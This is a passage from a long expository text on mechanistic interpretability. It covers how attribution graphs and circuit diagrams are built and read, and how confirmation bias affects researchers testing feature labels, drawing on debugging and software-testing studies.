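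They had more trouble working out what was wrong with the code. Even those who located the second bug took considerable time to understand it, because the Whyline traces the causes of an output and has no information about what the programmer intended. Like a ranked list of suspect code, the tool helped people find the fault but didn't help them recognise it. An attribution graph also traces causes without reference to intended behaviour.

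### Building and reading the Dallas graph

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model. Their prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They wanted to find out whether the model first identifies the state or takes a shortcut, such as recalling a memorised answer.

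The researchers use their judgement before there is any graph, when they choose a prompt and an output to explain. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the published examples come from the successes. Someone who learned to read graphs from these examples would probably expect the method to work more often than it does.

The software then builds the replacement model, in this case with a transcoder of 30 million features. It copies the original model's attention and holds it fixed. It also adds error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce on this prompt. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a reader cannot trace a cause back past them. When the prompt was a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could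 not trace why the model refused.

The graph's other nodes are the tokens in the prompt, the features active on them and the possible next tokens. Each edge covers only a direct effect, but a feature can also act through intermediate features. To include these indirect effects, the software takes the absolute size of each edge, or sets negative edges to zero, and scales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of scaled edges, the total influence along paths of every length is

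B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. As an invented example, suppose that "Austin" gets 0.6 of its input from a "say Austin" feature and 0.4 directly from a Texas feature, and that "say Austin" gets half of its own input from the Texas feature. The Texas feature's total influence on the answer is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, although its direct edge is only 0.4.

Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one short prompt about an acronym:

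| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or deleted ones. There is no single correct threshold for deleting nodes, so someone has to decide how much explanation to give up to get a readable graph. Users who keep the software's default may not notice that they have made this decision.

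The next step is to label the remaining features. Features that respond to or promote a particular word are fairly easy to label. The more abstract features in the middle layers are harder, and Ameisen and colleagues sometimes label them partly by their connections to other features. This is sensible, but it makes the reasoning somewhat circular. If a reader labels a feature "Texas" because it lies between "Dallas" and "Austin", the label is not independent evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step.

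Even features with a precise role are easy to mislabel. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they labeled features from examples of text, then checked the labels by computing every feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found numerous mistakes. For instance, they had labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Labels for features about geography or harmful requests can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every input.

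Readers also sort the features by hand into groups, or supernodes, shown as single boxes in the final diagram. For the Dallas prompt, these include "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". One of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas. It belongs in the group only because the legal part of its meaning doesn't seem to matter here. In a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. They tried automatic grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed to make their points about mechanisms. Grouping therefore depends on what the reader wants to explain, and someone explaining something else might well group the features differently.

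The finished diagram has the path through Texas, and another from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". There are also direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to combine the two-step route with a shortcut. The diagram leaves out many features with obvious roles, and these can be essential. Weiser found something similar in a student's compiler, where 115 of about 500 statements appeared in every non-trivial slice. A programmer explaining one error message would leave out most of these too, but the compiler wouldn't work without them.

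Lindsey and colleagues checked the diagram by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and drew a new graph, which had a group of California features in the place of the Texas features. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

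This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state on this prompt. Lindsey and colleagues had also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. Researchers still have to judge how strongly to change the features and over which layers. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Their method also guarantees that features within the range respond as the graph predicts, so agreement there isn't evidence that the graph is right. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

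Successful interventions on large groups of features don't confirm each arrow in the diagram. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of small changes in the replacement model and in the original model. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. A reader can therefore be more confident in the broad claim that Texas matters than in a long chain of individual features.

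### Questions that the graph leaves open

Suppose the model had answered "Houston". A programmer would want to know why it didn't say "Austin". The reason may be that some feature stayed inactive, but an attribution graph normally contains only active features. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem with hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher needs to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but the graph leaves them out because they are inactive.

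The researchers identified these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works when someone can think of a suitable comparison. The Whyline doesn't need one, because it can search the program for code that would have produced the missing output. A transcoder has tens of millions of inactive features on any prompt, and nothing marks the few that should have been active.

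It's unclear how much programmers miss these answers when they don't have them. In Ko and Myers's experiment, nobody asked the Whyline a "why didn't" question about the first bug, and nobody asked more than two about the second. The answers could take up to a minute, which frustrated participants. Ko and Myers couldn't tell whether participants had avoided the questions, overlooked them or not needed them.

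Because the graph doesn't explain attention, it can also miss the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and gave it three dates, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the tokens after "(B)" in the question, but not to anything that identified 1945 as correct. Weiser's slicing algorithm would have the same gap if it collected data dependencies but not the tests that control them. In the nine-line program above, it would include the multiplication but not the test on x that determines whether the multiplication runs. Researchers have begun to extend the method to attention, but *CLT-Forge* still holds attention fixed.

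A graph for one prompt also cannot answer a reachability question, such as whether the model goes through the state for every city. Even prompts that look alike can activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Labeling any one feature "say during" would therefore make it seem more general than it is.

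The transcoder's weights between features stay the same for every prompt, but they are hard to use as a general account of cause and effect because many of the largest connect features that are never active together, and so have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues can filter these out using statistics on which features are active together, but this also tends to hide cases where one feature regularly prevents another from becoming active.

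Trying related prompts can at least reveal what a label should cover. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a feature in Gemma-2 2B that apparently makes the model say "capital". On the Dallas prompt, the feature is active on the word "is", so from that graph alone it would look like a detector for "is". On other prompts it is also active on "the" and "as", but always just before the word "capital".

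### Labels and circuits that look too tidy

Some published circuits use larger components than transcoder features, often attention heads, each of which moves information between tokens in its own way. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in the small model Pythia-160M after an AI agent's experiments had failed to confirm the head's published label. Earlier researchers had found the head in a circuit for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". They had labeled it a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one.

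Haklay and colleagues tested a head labelled "previous-token head" on 150 examples of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. In all but very short passages, this is far more than chance would produce, so the label describes a real tendency. But a box in a circuit diagram has room for the label and not for this figure, and a reader who took the label literally would be wrong more often than right about where the head mainly attends.

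Researchers often look for a circuit using a whole dataset, which might seem to avoid the problem of generalising from one prompt. The usual methods score each connection on every example, average the scores, and keep the connections that score highest. To check the result, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and calculate

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to a wrong one, C is the circuit, G is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. This is a narrower test than whether an explanation matches what the model computes, because it looks only at the output.

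*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) showed that a circuit can pass this test even if it combines unrelated mechanisms. The researchers used two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a medium-sized language model, handles in different ways. One was addition, and the other was entity binding, which involved remembering which object was in which box. They looked for a circuit for each task, and then for a single circuit for an equal mixture of the two tasks.

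| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks were almost useless on each other's examples, but the circuit from the mixture did well on both. It shared 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, and 28% with both. Someone who saw only its diagram and scores could easily invent a single mechanism to explain it.

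Researchers wouldn't normally mix addition with boxes, but they might mix mechanisms without knowing it. Rai and colleagues made variants of four standard tasks, for example by changing the number of people in a sentence or the position of the object. They found a circuit for each variant, then tested pairs of circuits on each other's examples. Both circuits remained faithful in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one did, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other, and in seven neither did. For completing repeated sequences, both circuits remained faithful in all nine pairs, so the number of mechanisms depends on the task. A diagram labelled "the entity-binding circuit" may therefore combine several mechanisms, though a diagram for repeated sequences is less likely to.

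The scores also depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the model, for instance by setting its activations to zero or replacing them with averages. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite earlier work in which this choice alone could reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. Two diagrams with scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

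Several circuits may even explain the same behaviour equally well. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to search exhaustively for circuits. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and the same circuit could fit more than one algorithm. It is hard to tell whether large models allow as many explanations, because nobody can search all their circuits. But most methods return only one circuit, and finding one that reproduces the behaviour does not rule out others.

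Programmers can also take different slices of the same program, depending on how small a slice they want. They can settle disagreements by checking the program. Interpretability researchers can check the model too, but its weights don't determine which features or components they should use to describe it.

### Evidence on how people read the graphs

Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours per prompt to read a graph. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how its author printed out the activations for the Dallas graph and annotated them by hand over several days.

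Birardi and Paulo automated the grouping and compared the result with a person's published annotation of the Dallas graph for Gemma-2 2B. The person had put 21 features into five groups. The software put 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups, and completeness rose from 0.70 to 0.83. Birardi and Paulo then took prompts about the other 49 US states and tried to change each answer to "Austin" by activating the groups from the Dallas graph. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the person's groups, and none with random features. The person evidently chose those few features well, although this was only one graph.

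The comparison shows that both sets of groups have roughly the effects their names suggest. It doesn't measure what a reader would learn from either diagram, and a diagram with 458 features could be more complete but harder to check. The evaluation of *CLT-Forge* likewise covers whether the software reproduces earlier results and how well it scales, but not whether people interpret its graphs correctly.

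In *A Controlled Experiment for Program Comprehension* (Cornelissen, Zaidman and van Deursen, 2010), people answered questions about a program with or without a tool that visualised execution traces, which are records of single runs. Those with the tool needed 22% less time, and their answers were 43% more correct. An attribution graph is also a record of one run, so a similar experiment could compare people who have the graph with people who have only the prompt, the output and the ability to try other prompts. It should include some questions that the graph can't answer, such as why the model didn't give another answer or whether it would use the same route for another city, to measure how often people take an answer from the graph anyway.

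## Testing a hypothesis and the pull towards confirmation

A feature label or a circuit diagram is a hypothesis about a network, and the researcher who proposes it has to choose how to test it. Psychologists have studied such choices since 1960, when Peter Wason published an experiment that asked people to discover a simple rule about numbers.

### The 2-4-6 task

In one experiment, the experimenter tells a participant that 2-4-6 fits a rule. The participant proposes other sets of three numbers, hears whether each one fits, and announces the rule when ready. *Positive Bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the usual mistake. Someone who suspects that the numbers must increase by two will try 8-10-12, hear that it fits, and confidently announce that rule. Someone who suspects the pattern X-2X-3X will try 3-6-9, with the same result. The real rule is only that the numbers must ascend.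 Participants would have to try a set that their own rule excludes, such as 20-23-26, to discover this, and they tend not to.

*Sensible reasoning in two tasks* reports that later studies generally supported Wason's view that most people ignore other hypotheses and collect examples of their favourite one. Psychologists came to treat this as a standard case of confirmation bias. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) replied that much of what is called confirmation bias is better understood as a preference for positive tests, which are often sensible. Someone who thinks the rule is "increasing by two" and tries 8-10-12 may honestly want to know whether the hypothesis is wrong. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers below ten", 8-10-12 would not have fit it, and the positive test would have refuted the hypothesis.

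Whether a test can refute a hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is wrong:

| The suspected rule is | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | No | Yes |
| Too broad | Yes | No |
| Partly right, with exceptions both ways | Yes | Yes |

Positive tests work poorly in Wason's task because the real rule is so broad that almost any first guess is too narrow.

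A feature usually fails to activate on some passages that fit its label and activates on some that don't. The invented "contract" feature from the discussion of labels fails to activate on 10% of contracts and activates on 4% of other passages. A researcher who wants to find an error quickly is therefore likely to find one sooner by testing contracts, as Klayman and Ha would predict. But testing contracts alone cannot reveal the larger problem, which is the label's low precision: many of the passages that activate the feature are not contracts.

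Unlike Wason's participants, interpretability researchers can start from passages on which the feature fires, as Huang and colleagues did, and check whether the label covers them. In this example, 82% of such passages would contradict the label, as long as the sample includes weak activations.

### How programmers test their hypotheses

Software testers start from a hypothesis that someone else wrote down: that the program does what its specification describes. In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994) ran two experiments with testers of varying expertise and found that they tended to test only the functions the specification described. Greater expertise and more complete specifications only partly reduced this tendency. In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman also had testers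 talk aloud as they worked, and concluded that the specification drove the hypotheses they tested.

Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, report three repetitions of an experiment first run at the University of Oulu in Finland. In the original, 43 master's students designed tests for a music application from its written requirements. Their lectures had specifically encouraged them to think of tests that the requirements did not mention. The researchers identified 18 possible tests of stated behaviour and 50 of behaviour that the requirements left open, and gave each student the score

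z = c/18 − i/50,

where c is the number of tests of stated behaviour the student wrote and i is the number of other tests. A student with no preference would score about zero. All 42 students with usable tests scored above zero, the lowest at 0.06.

That result is consistent, but the measure is strict. A student who wrote six tests of each sort would score 0.21 and count as biased. Checking stated behaviour first is also reasonable, and such tests can still expose faults. The better reason to worry is that the neglected tests are valuable. In a 2013 industry experiment by Causevic and colleagues, negative tests were more likely than positive ones to detect defects.

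Half the Oulu students had 30 minutes and the rest had an hour, which made no significant difference to their scores. But when Salman and colleagues pooled the original experiment with its repetitions, time pressure significantly increased the preference for stated behaviour. Researchers who test labels shortly before a deadline may want to keep this in mind.

Some evidence suggests that research training reduces confirmation bias. Calikli and Bener found significantly less of it among people employed as researchers than among people in other software jobs, while experience in development and testing had no effect. However, they measured bias with adapted versions of Wason's tasks, and doing well on these may not make someone careful when testing a favoured explanation of a circuit.

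In debugging, programmers have to come up with the hypothesis themselves. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of the research, notes that confirmation bias sometimes leads them to misidentify why a program failed. For *A Tale from the Trenches* (2020), Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues watched ten developers at a software start-up for up to an hour each to see how often biases affect ordinary work. They recorded 2,084 actions and judged that 953 involved at least one cognitive bias. Developers later undid, redid or discarded 80% of the biased actions, compared with 31% of the others.

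The most common problem was fixation, in which a developer holds on to an early assumption despite evidence against it. It accounted for 428 of the 759 biased actions that developers reversed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues put confirmation bias in a separate category, "preconceptions", which accounted for only 69. The boundary between the two is unclear, since ignoring evidence against a belief is part of what most people mean by confirmation bias. The researchers worked from recordings of whole sessions, so knowing that an action had failed may have made it look more biased to them.

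In one of their cases, a developer whose query returned nothing was sure that the syntax was wrong and tried five variations. None had run, because the programming environment had stopped working, and the developer had to try them all again after restarting it. An interpretability researcher could waste time in the same way if a coding error kept an intervention from reaching the model. Every feature would then seem irrelevant, however good its label. Deleting the output of a whole layer ought to ruin the model's answer, so an unchanged answer would reveal the error at once.

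### Giving people hypotheses to test

Programmers may cling to a hypothesis partly because they can't think of another. Alaboudi and LaToza (2020), in *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, examined recordings of three developers who broadcast their work online. One spent about 20 minutes testing wrong explanations for an error message. Then two viewers suggested that the program was not linked properly to the OpenCV library. The developer searched for "link to openCv" and soon had a fix.

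In the main experiment, 20 students from a graduate software course, many of them working developers, debugged three web programs of 36 to 45 lines. They wrote down their hypotheses at three stages: after seeing the program misbehave, after reading the code, and while editing and running it. Without aid, they produced a median of two hypotheses per bug, although the experimenters had asked for as many as possible. In the first stage, 3 of the 27 hypotheses were correct, and by the end 15 of 38 were.

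For some bugs, participants received two possible fault locations or two possible hypotheses when they first saw the code. In each pair, the first was wrong and the second was correct. Participants fixed the bug in 11 of 20 attempts without an aid, 13 of 20 with locations, and 16 of 20 with hypotheses. After adjusting for experience, knowledge and task, Alaboudi and LaToza estimate that hypotheses multiplied the odds of success by about six (p = 0.04). The success rate rose from 55% without an aid to 80% with hypotheses, a smaller difference than most people would infer from the odds.

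As in other experiments with very short programs, locations could hardly have helped much. The hypotheses also came with instructions for testing them, and some of those instructions nearly revealed the solution. For one bug, they included the code `callback.bind(this)`, which was more or less the fix. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the hypotheses from the effect of the instructions. It does suggest that a tool can offer a wrong hypothesis without doing much harm if it also offers the right one and people can check both. The DIRTY tool in the decompiler study offered only one name for each variable, so its users had no competing suggestion to prompt a check.

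### Eight practitioners debug an image model

*From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of an interpretability tool test hypotheses. In interviews, eight machine-learning researchers and engineers thought aloud for about 40 minutes while debugging CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Only one had used activation steering before, a technique that strengthens or weakens parts of a model's internal activity to change its output.

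The participants worked in a web tool called SemanticLens. An SAE divided CLIP's representation of an image into components. The tool ranked these by attribution, which it computed for component j as

Rⱼ = aⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ,

where aⱼ is the component's activation and y is the model's score for a particular answer. The derivative measures sensitivity, as in a gradient map. For each component, users could read a short description and look at the images that activated it most. They could also move a slider m, which changed the activation to

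aⱼ′ = aⱼ(1 + m).

Setting m to −1 removed the component, and setting m to 1 doubled it. The tool then reran the model and displayed the new prediction.

Participants investigated two faults, with two images for each. In one task, words written over an image caused CLIP to misclassify it. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards one of lower status, such as from doctor to nurse. Participants knew the correct answer for every image. In each task they started with only the attributions and descriptions, and got the sliders once they had begun to form a hypothesis or stopped making progress.

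| | Words on the image | Gender and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the responsible component | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average attempts needed | 2.1 | 1.5 |

When they had only attributions, all eight participants looked for links between components and predictions. One said it was possible to guess that the model had recognised the text. Once they had sliders, all eight completed at least one causal test, changing a component and judging what happened. Six stated a hypothesis first. One of them, working on the jobs task, expected the prediction to "jump to CEO" if a certain concept mattered less, and then confirmed it.

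The other two reached the right answer by experimenting with the sliders. One of them corrected the misread text on the fourth attempt without recognising the fault or identifying the component that caused it. Some students in the Tetris experiment also removed the symptom without correcting its cause.

Seven of the eight participants suppressed components they suspected of causing the error. Only two strengthened components that supported the right answer. One participant did both, first weakening the components for text and then strengthening those for bananas, after which "zebra" fell from 72% to 11% and "banana" rose to 80%. Labarta and colleagues suggest that the interface encouraged suppression because it ranked components by their contribution to the wrong answer. Participants may have just acted on the components at the top of the list.

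Suppressing a suspected component is a positive test, and the test could have failed, since the prediction could have stayed the same. It is difficult to decide what a corrected prediction proves. One participant called it "a proof for the hypothesis". Another would say only that the slider and the output were correlated, which is too modest, because moving the slider did cause the output to change. It remained uncertain whether the component had the role that its description suggested. Five participants mentioned limits to their conclusions unprompted, and one of them asked whether changing one concept also affected others.

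The sliders seem to have changed participants' reasons for trusting the explanations. One participant first trusted them because they were consistent with the image and the prediction, and later because users could change a component and check the result. After steering, six of the eight participants gave reasons of the second kind. Three wanted further evidence, such as results on a full test set. Only one understood that the slider multiplied a component's activation. Others thought they were adjusting weights or retraining the model, so they trusted the test result without quite knowing what they had tested.

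Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that the success rate shows little. Participants always used attributions before sliders and did the text task before the jobs task, so practice may explain some of the change in their reasoning and some of the fall in attempts. The faults were also visible in the images, and one participant asked for a problem that they "genuinely could not figure out" unaided. Because every participant corrected every fault, the experiment couldn't have detected a difference between a good tool and a mediocre one. The study is good evidence that practitioners will run causal tests when a tool makes them easy, but weak evidence about whether they interpret the results correctly.

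### What a random control is worth

Labarta and colleagues don't report anyone suppressing an unrelated component for comparison. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain component is responsible for an error. If it is responsible, removing it will flip the output to the right answer 95% of the time. Let q be the chance that removing an innocent component flips the output anyway. By Bayes' rule, the user's belief after seeing a flip should be

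P(responsible | flip) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × q).

The answer depends heavily on q:

| Chance that an innocent component flips the output | Belief after a flip | Belief after no flip |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.01 |

In both rows, the user sees the error corrected after removing the suspect. This result should barely change their mind in the top row but should nearly settle the question in the bottom row. A user who has tested only the suspect can't tell which row applies. A high q is quite possible if the model gave the two answers nearly equal probability, since any disturbance might then change its answer.

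Testing several components raises the chance of blaming the wrong one. If q is 5%, a user who removes four innocent components one at a time has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one flip, assuming the results are independent. If q is 60%, the chance is 97%, so a user who stops at the first flip will usually blame an innocent component.

The user can estimate q by removing components at random. If 12 of 20 random components flip the output, the user is probably in the top row. If none of the 20 does, q could still plausibly be as high as 14%, which would make the belief after a flip 0.63. It would take about 60 components with no flips to lower that limit to 5%. Moving 60 sliders by hand would be tedious, but a tool could run the comparison automatically and display the result next to the user's own.

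For a fair comparison, the random components must be active on the same image, and removing them must change the representation by about as much as removing the suspected component does. Most SAE components are inactive on any given image, and removing an inactive component changes nothing. A control made up of inactive components would therefore always give a q of zero and make every suspected component look responsible. Some interpretability studies already include a control of this general kind, such as the random features in Birardi and Paulo's experiment on state capitals.

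Even a good control tests only whether the component matters more than others do. It can't show that a component labelled "text" represents text.

### Explaining away a failed test

When a test goes against a hypothesis, people may look for reasons to discount the result. Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, studied this with scatterplots that contained a trend and separate clusters of about equal prominence. They labelled the same kinds of plot with different pairs of variables, some that most people believe are causally linked, such as study time and grades, and others that most people think are unrelated. Sixty people took part online, and ten more took part in person, thinking aloud.

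Participants with a strong causal belief more often reported a trend. When a pattern conflicted with their beliefs, they tended to explain it away by proposing missing data, a biased sample or a variable that wasn't in the chart. Some of these explanations could have been right, but participants came up with them mainly when they disliked the pattern.

When ablating a component does not have the expected effect, interpretability researchers can argue that another pathway compensated for it. Neural networks do compensate in this way, but a researcher who offers this explanation only when a favourite component turns out not to matter makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. Researchers can test for compensation with another experiment. If a second component took over, removing both should change the output, and removing the second along with a random component should not.

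### Explanations of random networks

A more drastic control replaces the whole network with one that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found places in the fish's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures. It tested many places without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some matched by chance.

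The paper's demonstration uses BERT with random weights in place of its trained ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and tested whether its activity correlated with whether each review was positive or negative. Several correlations were significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, which about one in twenty comparisons will pass by luck. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activity, also predicted the sentiment with some success.

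A statistical correction removes correlations like these. Other cases are harder because the effect is much larger than chance would produce but no larger than in a random network. The paper collects examples for most of the field's methods. Heap and colleagues (2025) found apparently interpretable SAE features in randomly initialised transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Méloux and colleagues found circuits in random toy networks, and Sutter and colleagues showed that methods for matching a network to a simpler algorithm can also succeed on random networks.

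Some such explanations may still be true, because a random network still receives real text and its activity differs from one word to another. If a feature in a random network responds to the word "Texas", that label may well be correct. But the label isn't evidence that training taught the network something about Texas, and many interpretability findings are interesting only because of that further claim about training.

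The obvious remedy is to repeat the analysis on a randomised network, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did for saliency maps. The paper reports that, for probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects considerably smaller. Researchers can also randomise a single block of the network or use a partly trained version, depending on what they want to rule out. These comparisons are easy to run, and few other sciences have anything like them, since nobody can make a copy of a brain that is identical except for having learned nothing.

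### The dispute over subspace patching

An intervention can have the predicted effect and still mislead researchers, even when random controls have no effect. In subspace patching, a researcher replaces the part of a model's activity that lies along some direction with the value from another input. If the output changes as predicted, the researcher concludes that the model uses that direction to represent whatever differs between the two inputs. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that the patch can instead change the output by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.

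A model with just two numbers in its activity shows how this could happen. Its state is (−1, 0) for one input and (1, 0) for the other. Later layers respond only to the second number, which is 0 for both inputs. Patching either number alone from the second input's state into the first's therefore doesn't change the output.

Now patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The first state has a component of −1/√2 in this direction and the second has 1/√2, so the patch adds √2 × v, which is (1, 1). The result is

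(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The patch changes the second number from 0 to 1, and the output changes. The inputs differed in a number that the model does not use, and the patch converted that difference into a change in a number that normally stays constant. The result misleadingly looks as if the patch transferred information that the model was using.

Researchers often find the direction to patch by searching for one that produces the desired effect, and such a search could easily find the diagonal. Comparing it with random directions would make it look even more convincing, because most of them would have much less effect. Patching the two parts separately would expose the problem, as would noticing that the model never reaches the state (0, 1) by itself.

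In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered explanations that most researchers would find intuitive and desirable. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its patches. They still credited the examples with moving the field forward.

The arithmetic of the two-number model is correct, so a successful patch alone cannot prove that a model uses a direction. But the reply weakens the case for rejecting every explanation that meets the formal definition of an illusion. Neither side has shown how often large models in general behave like the two-number model. A researcher who reports a successful patch can also report whether its parts work separately and whether the patched activity resembles anything the model produces on real inputs.

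### Remedies for biased testing

Deciding beforehand what would count against a favourite hypothesis can limit its influence. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) did this for a network of about 104,000 parameters that processes sequences of brackets. Before analysing the network, McCann set numerical thresholds for four tests of a complete explanation. The tests measured how well the explanation matches the network's outputs and its weights, and how accurately it predicts the effects of two kinds of intervention.

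The explanation missed the threshold for outputs by a factor of 1.74. Without a threshold, a researcher might have called that a close match. The explanation passed the other three thresholds, but McCann points out that it could not have failed them. It consisted of the network's own weights with notes on what they do, so the weights were bound to match.

In the intervention tests, McCann had planned to predict the effects with a quick gradient-based approximation, but on three of five trained networks its predictions were negatively correlated with the measured effects. McCann replaced it with integrated gradients, and the correlation rose above 0.9995. This is not evidence for the explanation, because the predictions of integrated gradients equal the measured effects by mathematical necessity, apart from small numerical errors. The thresholds became informative again only when McCann used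 one network to predict the effects in another. There the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the required 0.99. A threshold fixed in advance is therefore of little use unless the test can fail and readers know when the researcher changed the method. McCann disclosed both problems, which many readers would not have found for themselves.

Another remedy is to write down a rival hypothesis and look for a test on which the two predict different results. Psychologists widely believe that people test hypotheses more fairly when they have a clear alternative in mind. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation. A neuron is active when a model uses a masculine word for "doctor". If all the doctors in the data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron might represent either doctors or men. Only the first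 would suggest that the model infers a person's gender from their job. A researcher can test a sentence about a man with another job to choose between the hypotheses, since more sentences about male doctors would fit both.

Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and think many current claims don't meet this standard. Intervening on a feature often affects several behaviours, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or has the same effect as intervening on a quite different feature. A researcher with a rival hypothesis in mind is more likely to notice these problems. Alaboudi and LaToza's debugging experiment suggests that a tool could supply the rival hypothesis. For example, a feature page might show two plausible labels and an input that would distinguish them, though nobody appears to have tested whether this helps interpretability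 researchers as much as it helped programmers.

Rival hypotheses can also come from other people. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that they could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers could attach replications, failed replications and criticisms to published work at any time. It would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that readers could see what else is in doubt when an experiment or assumption fails. The checks they list include running a method on random models and reporting cases where it did not work.

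Much of this criticism already exists, but it is scattered across forum threads, chat servers and private messages. Collecting it would be useful even if it had no effect on anyone's biases. The platform is only a proposal, so we don't yet know whether it would also make researchers test their own hypotheses harder. But reviewers would have an advantage over the original researchers, because they would have less reason to want the hypothesis to be true. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The Oulu students are a reason to take that warning seriously, because they mostly wrote tests for the behaviour their requirements listed.

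## Feeling that one understands

A researcher who has tested a feature label could always test it again, on more text or with another intervention, but eventually has to decide that the explanation is good enough. Programmers make a similar decision when they stop reading code and start changing it. Usually neither has a rule for when to stop, so they stop when they feel that they understand.

In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, the philosopher of science Ylikoski (2009) distinguishes the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, which Ylikoski considers an ability. People who understand a system can predict what it will do, change it successfully, and say what would have happened if things had been different. The feeling works as a signal to stop looking, which is useful because complete understanding of anything would take enormous effort, but the signal can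 come too early.

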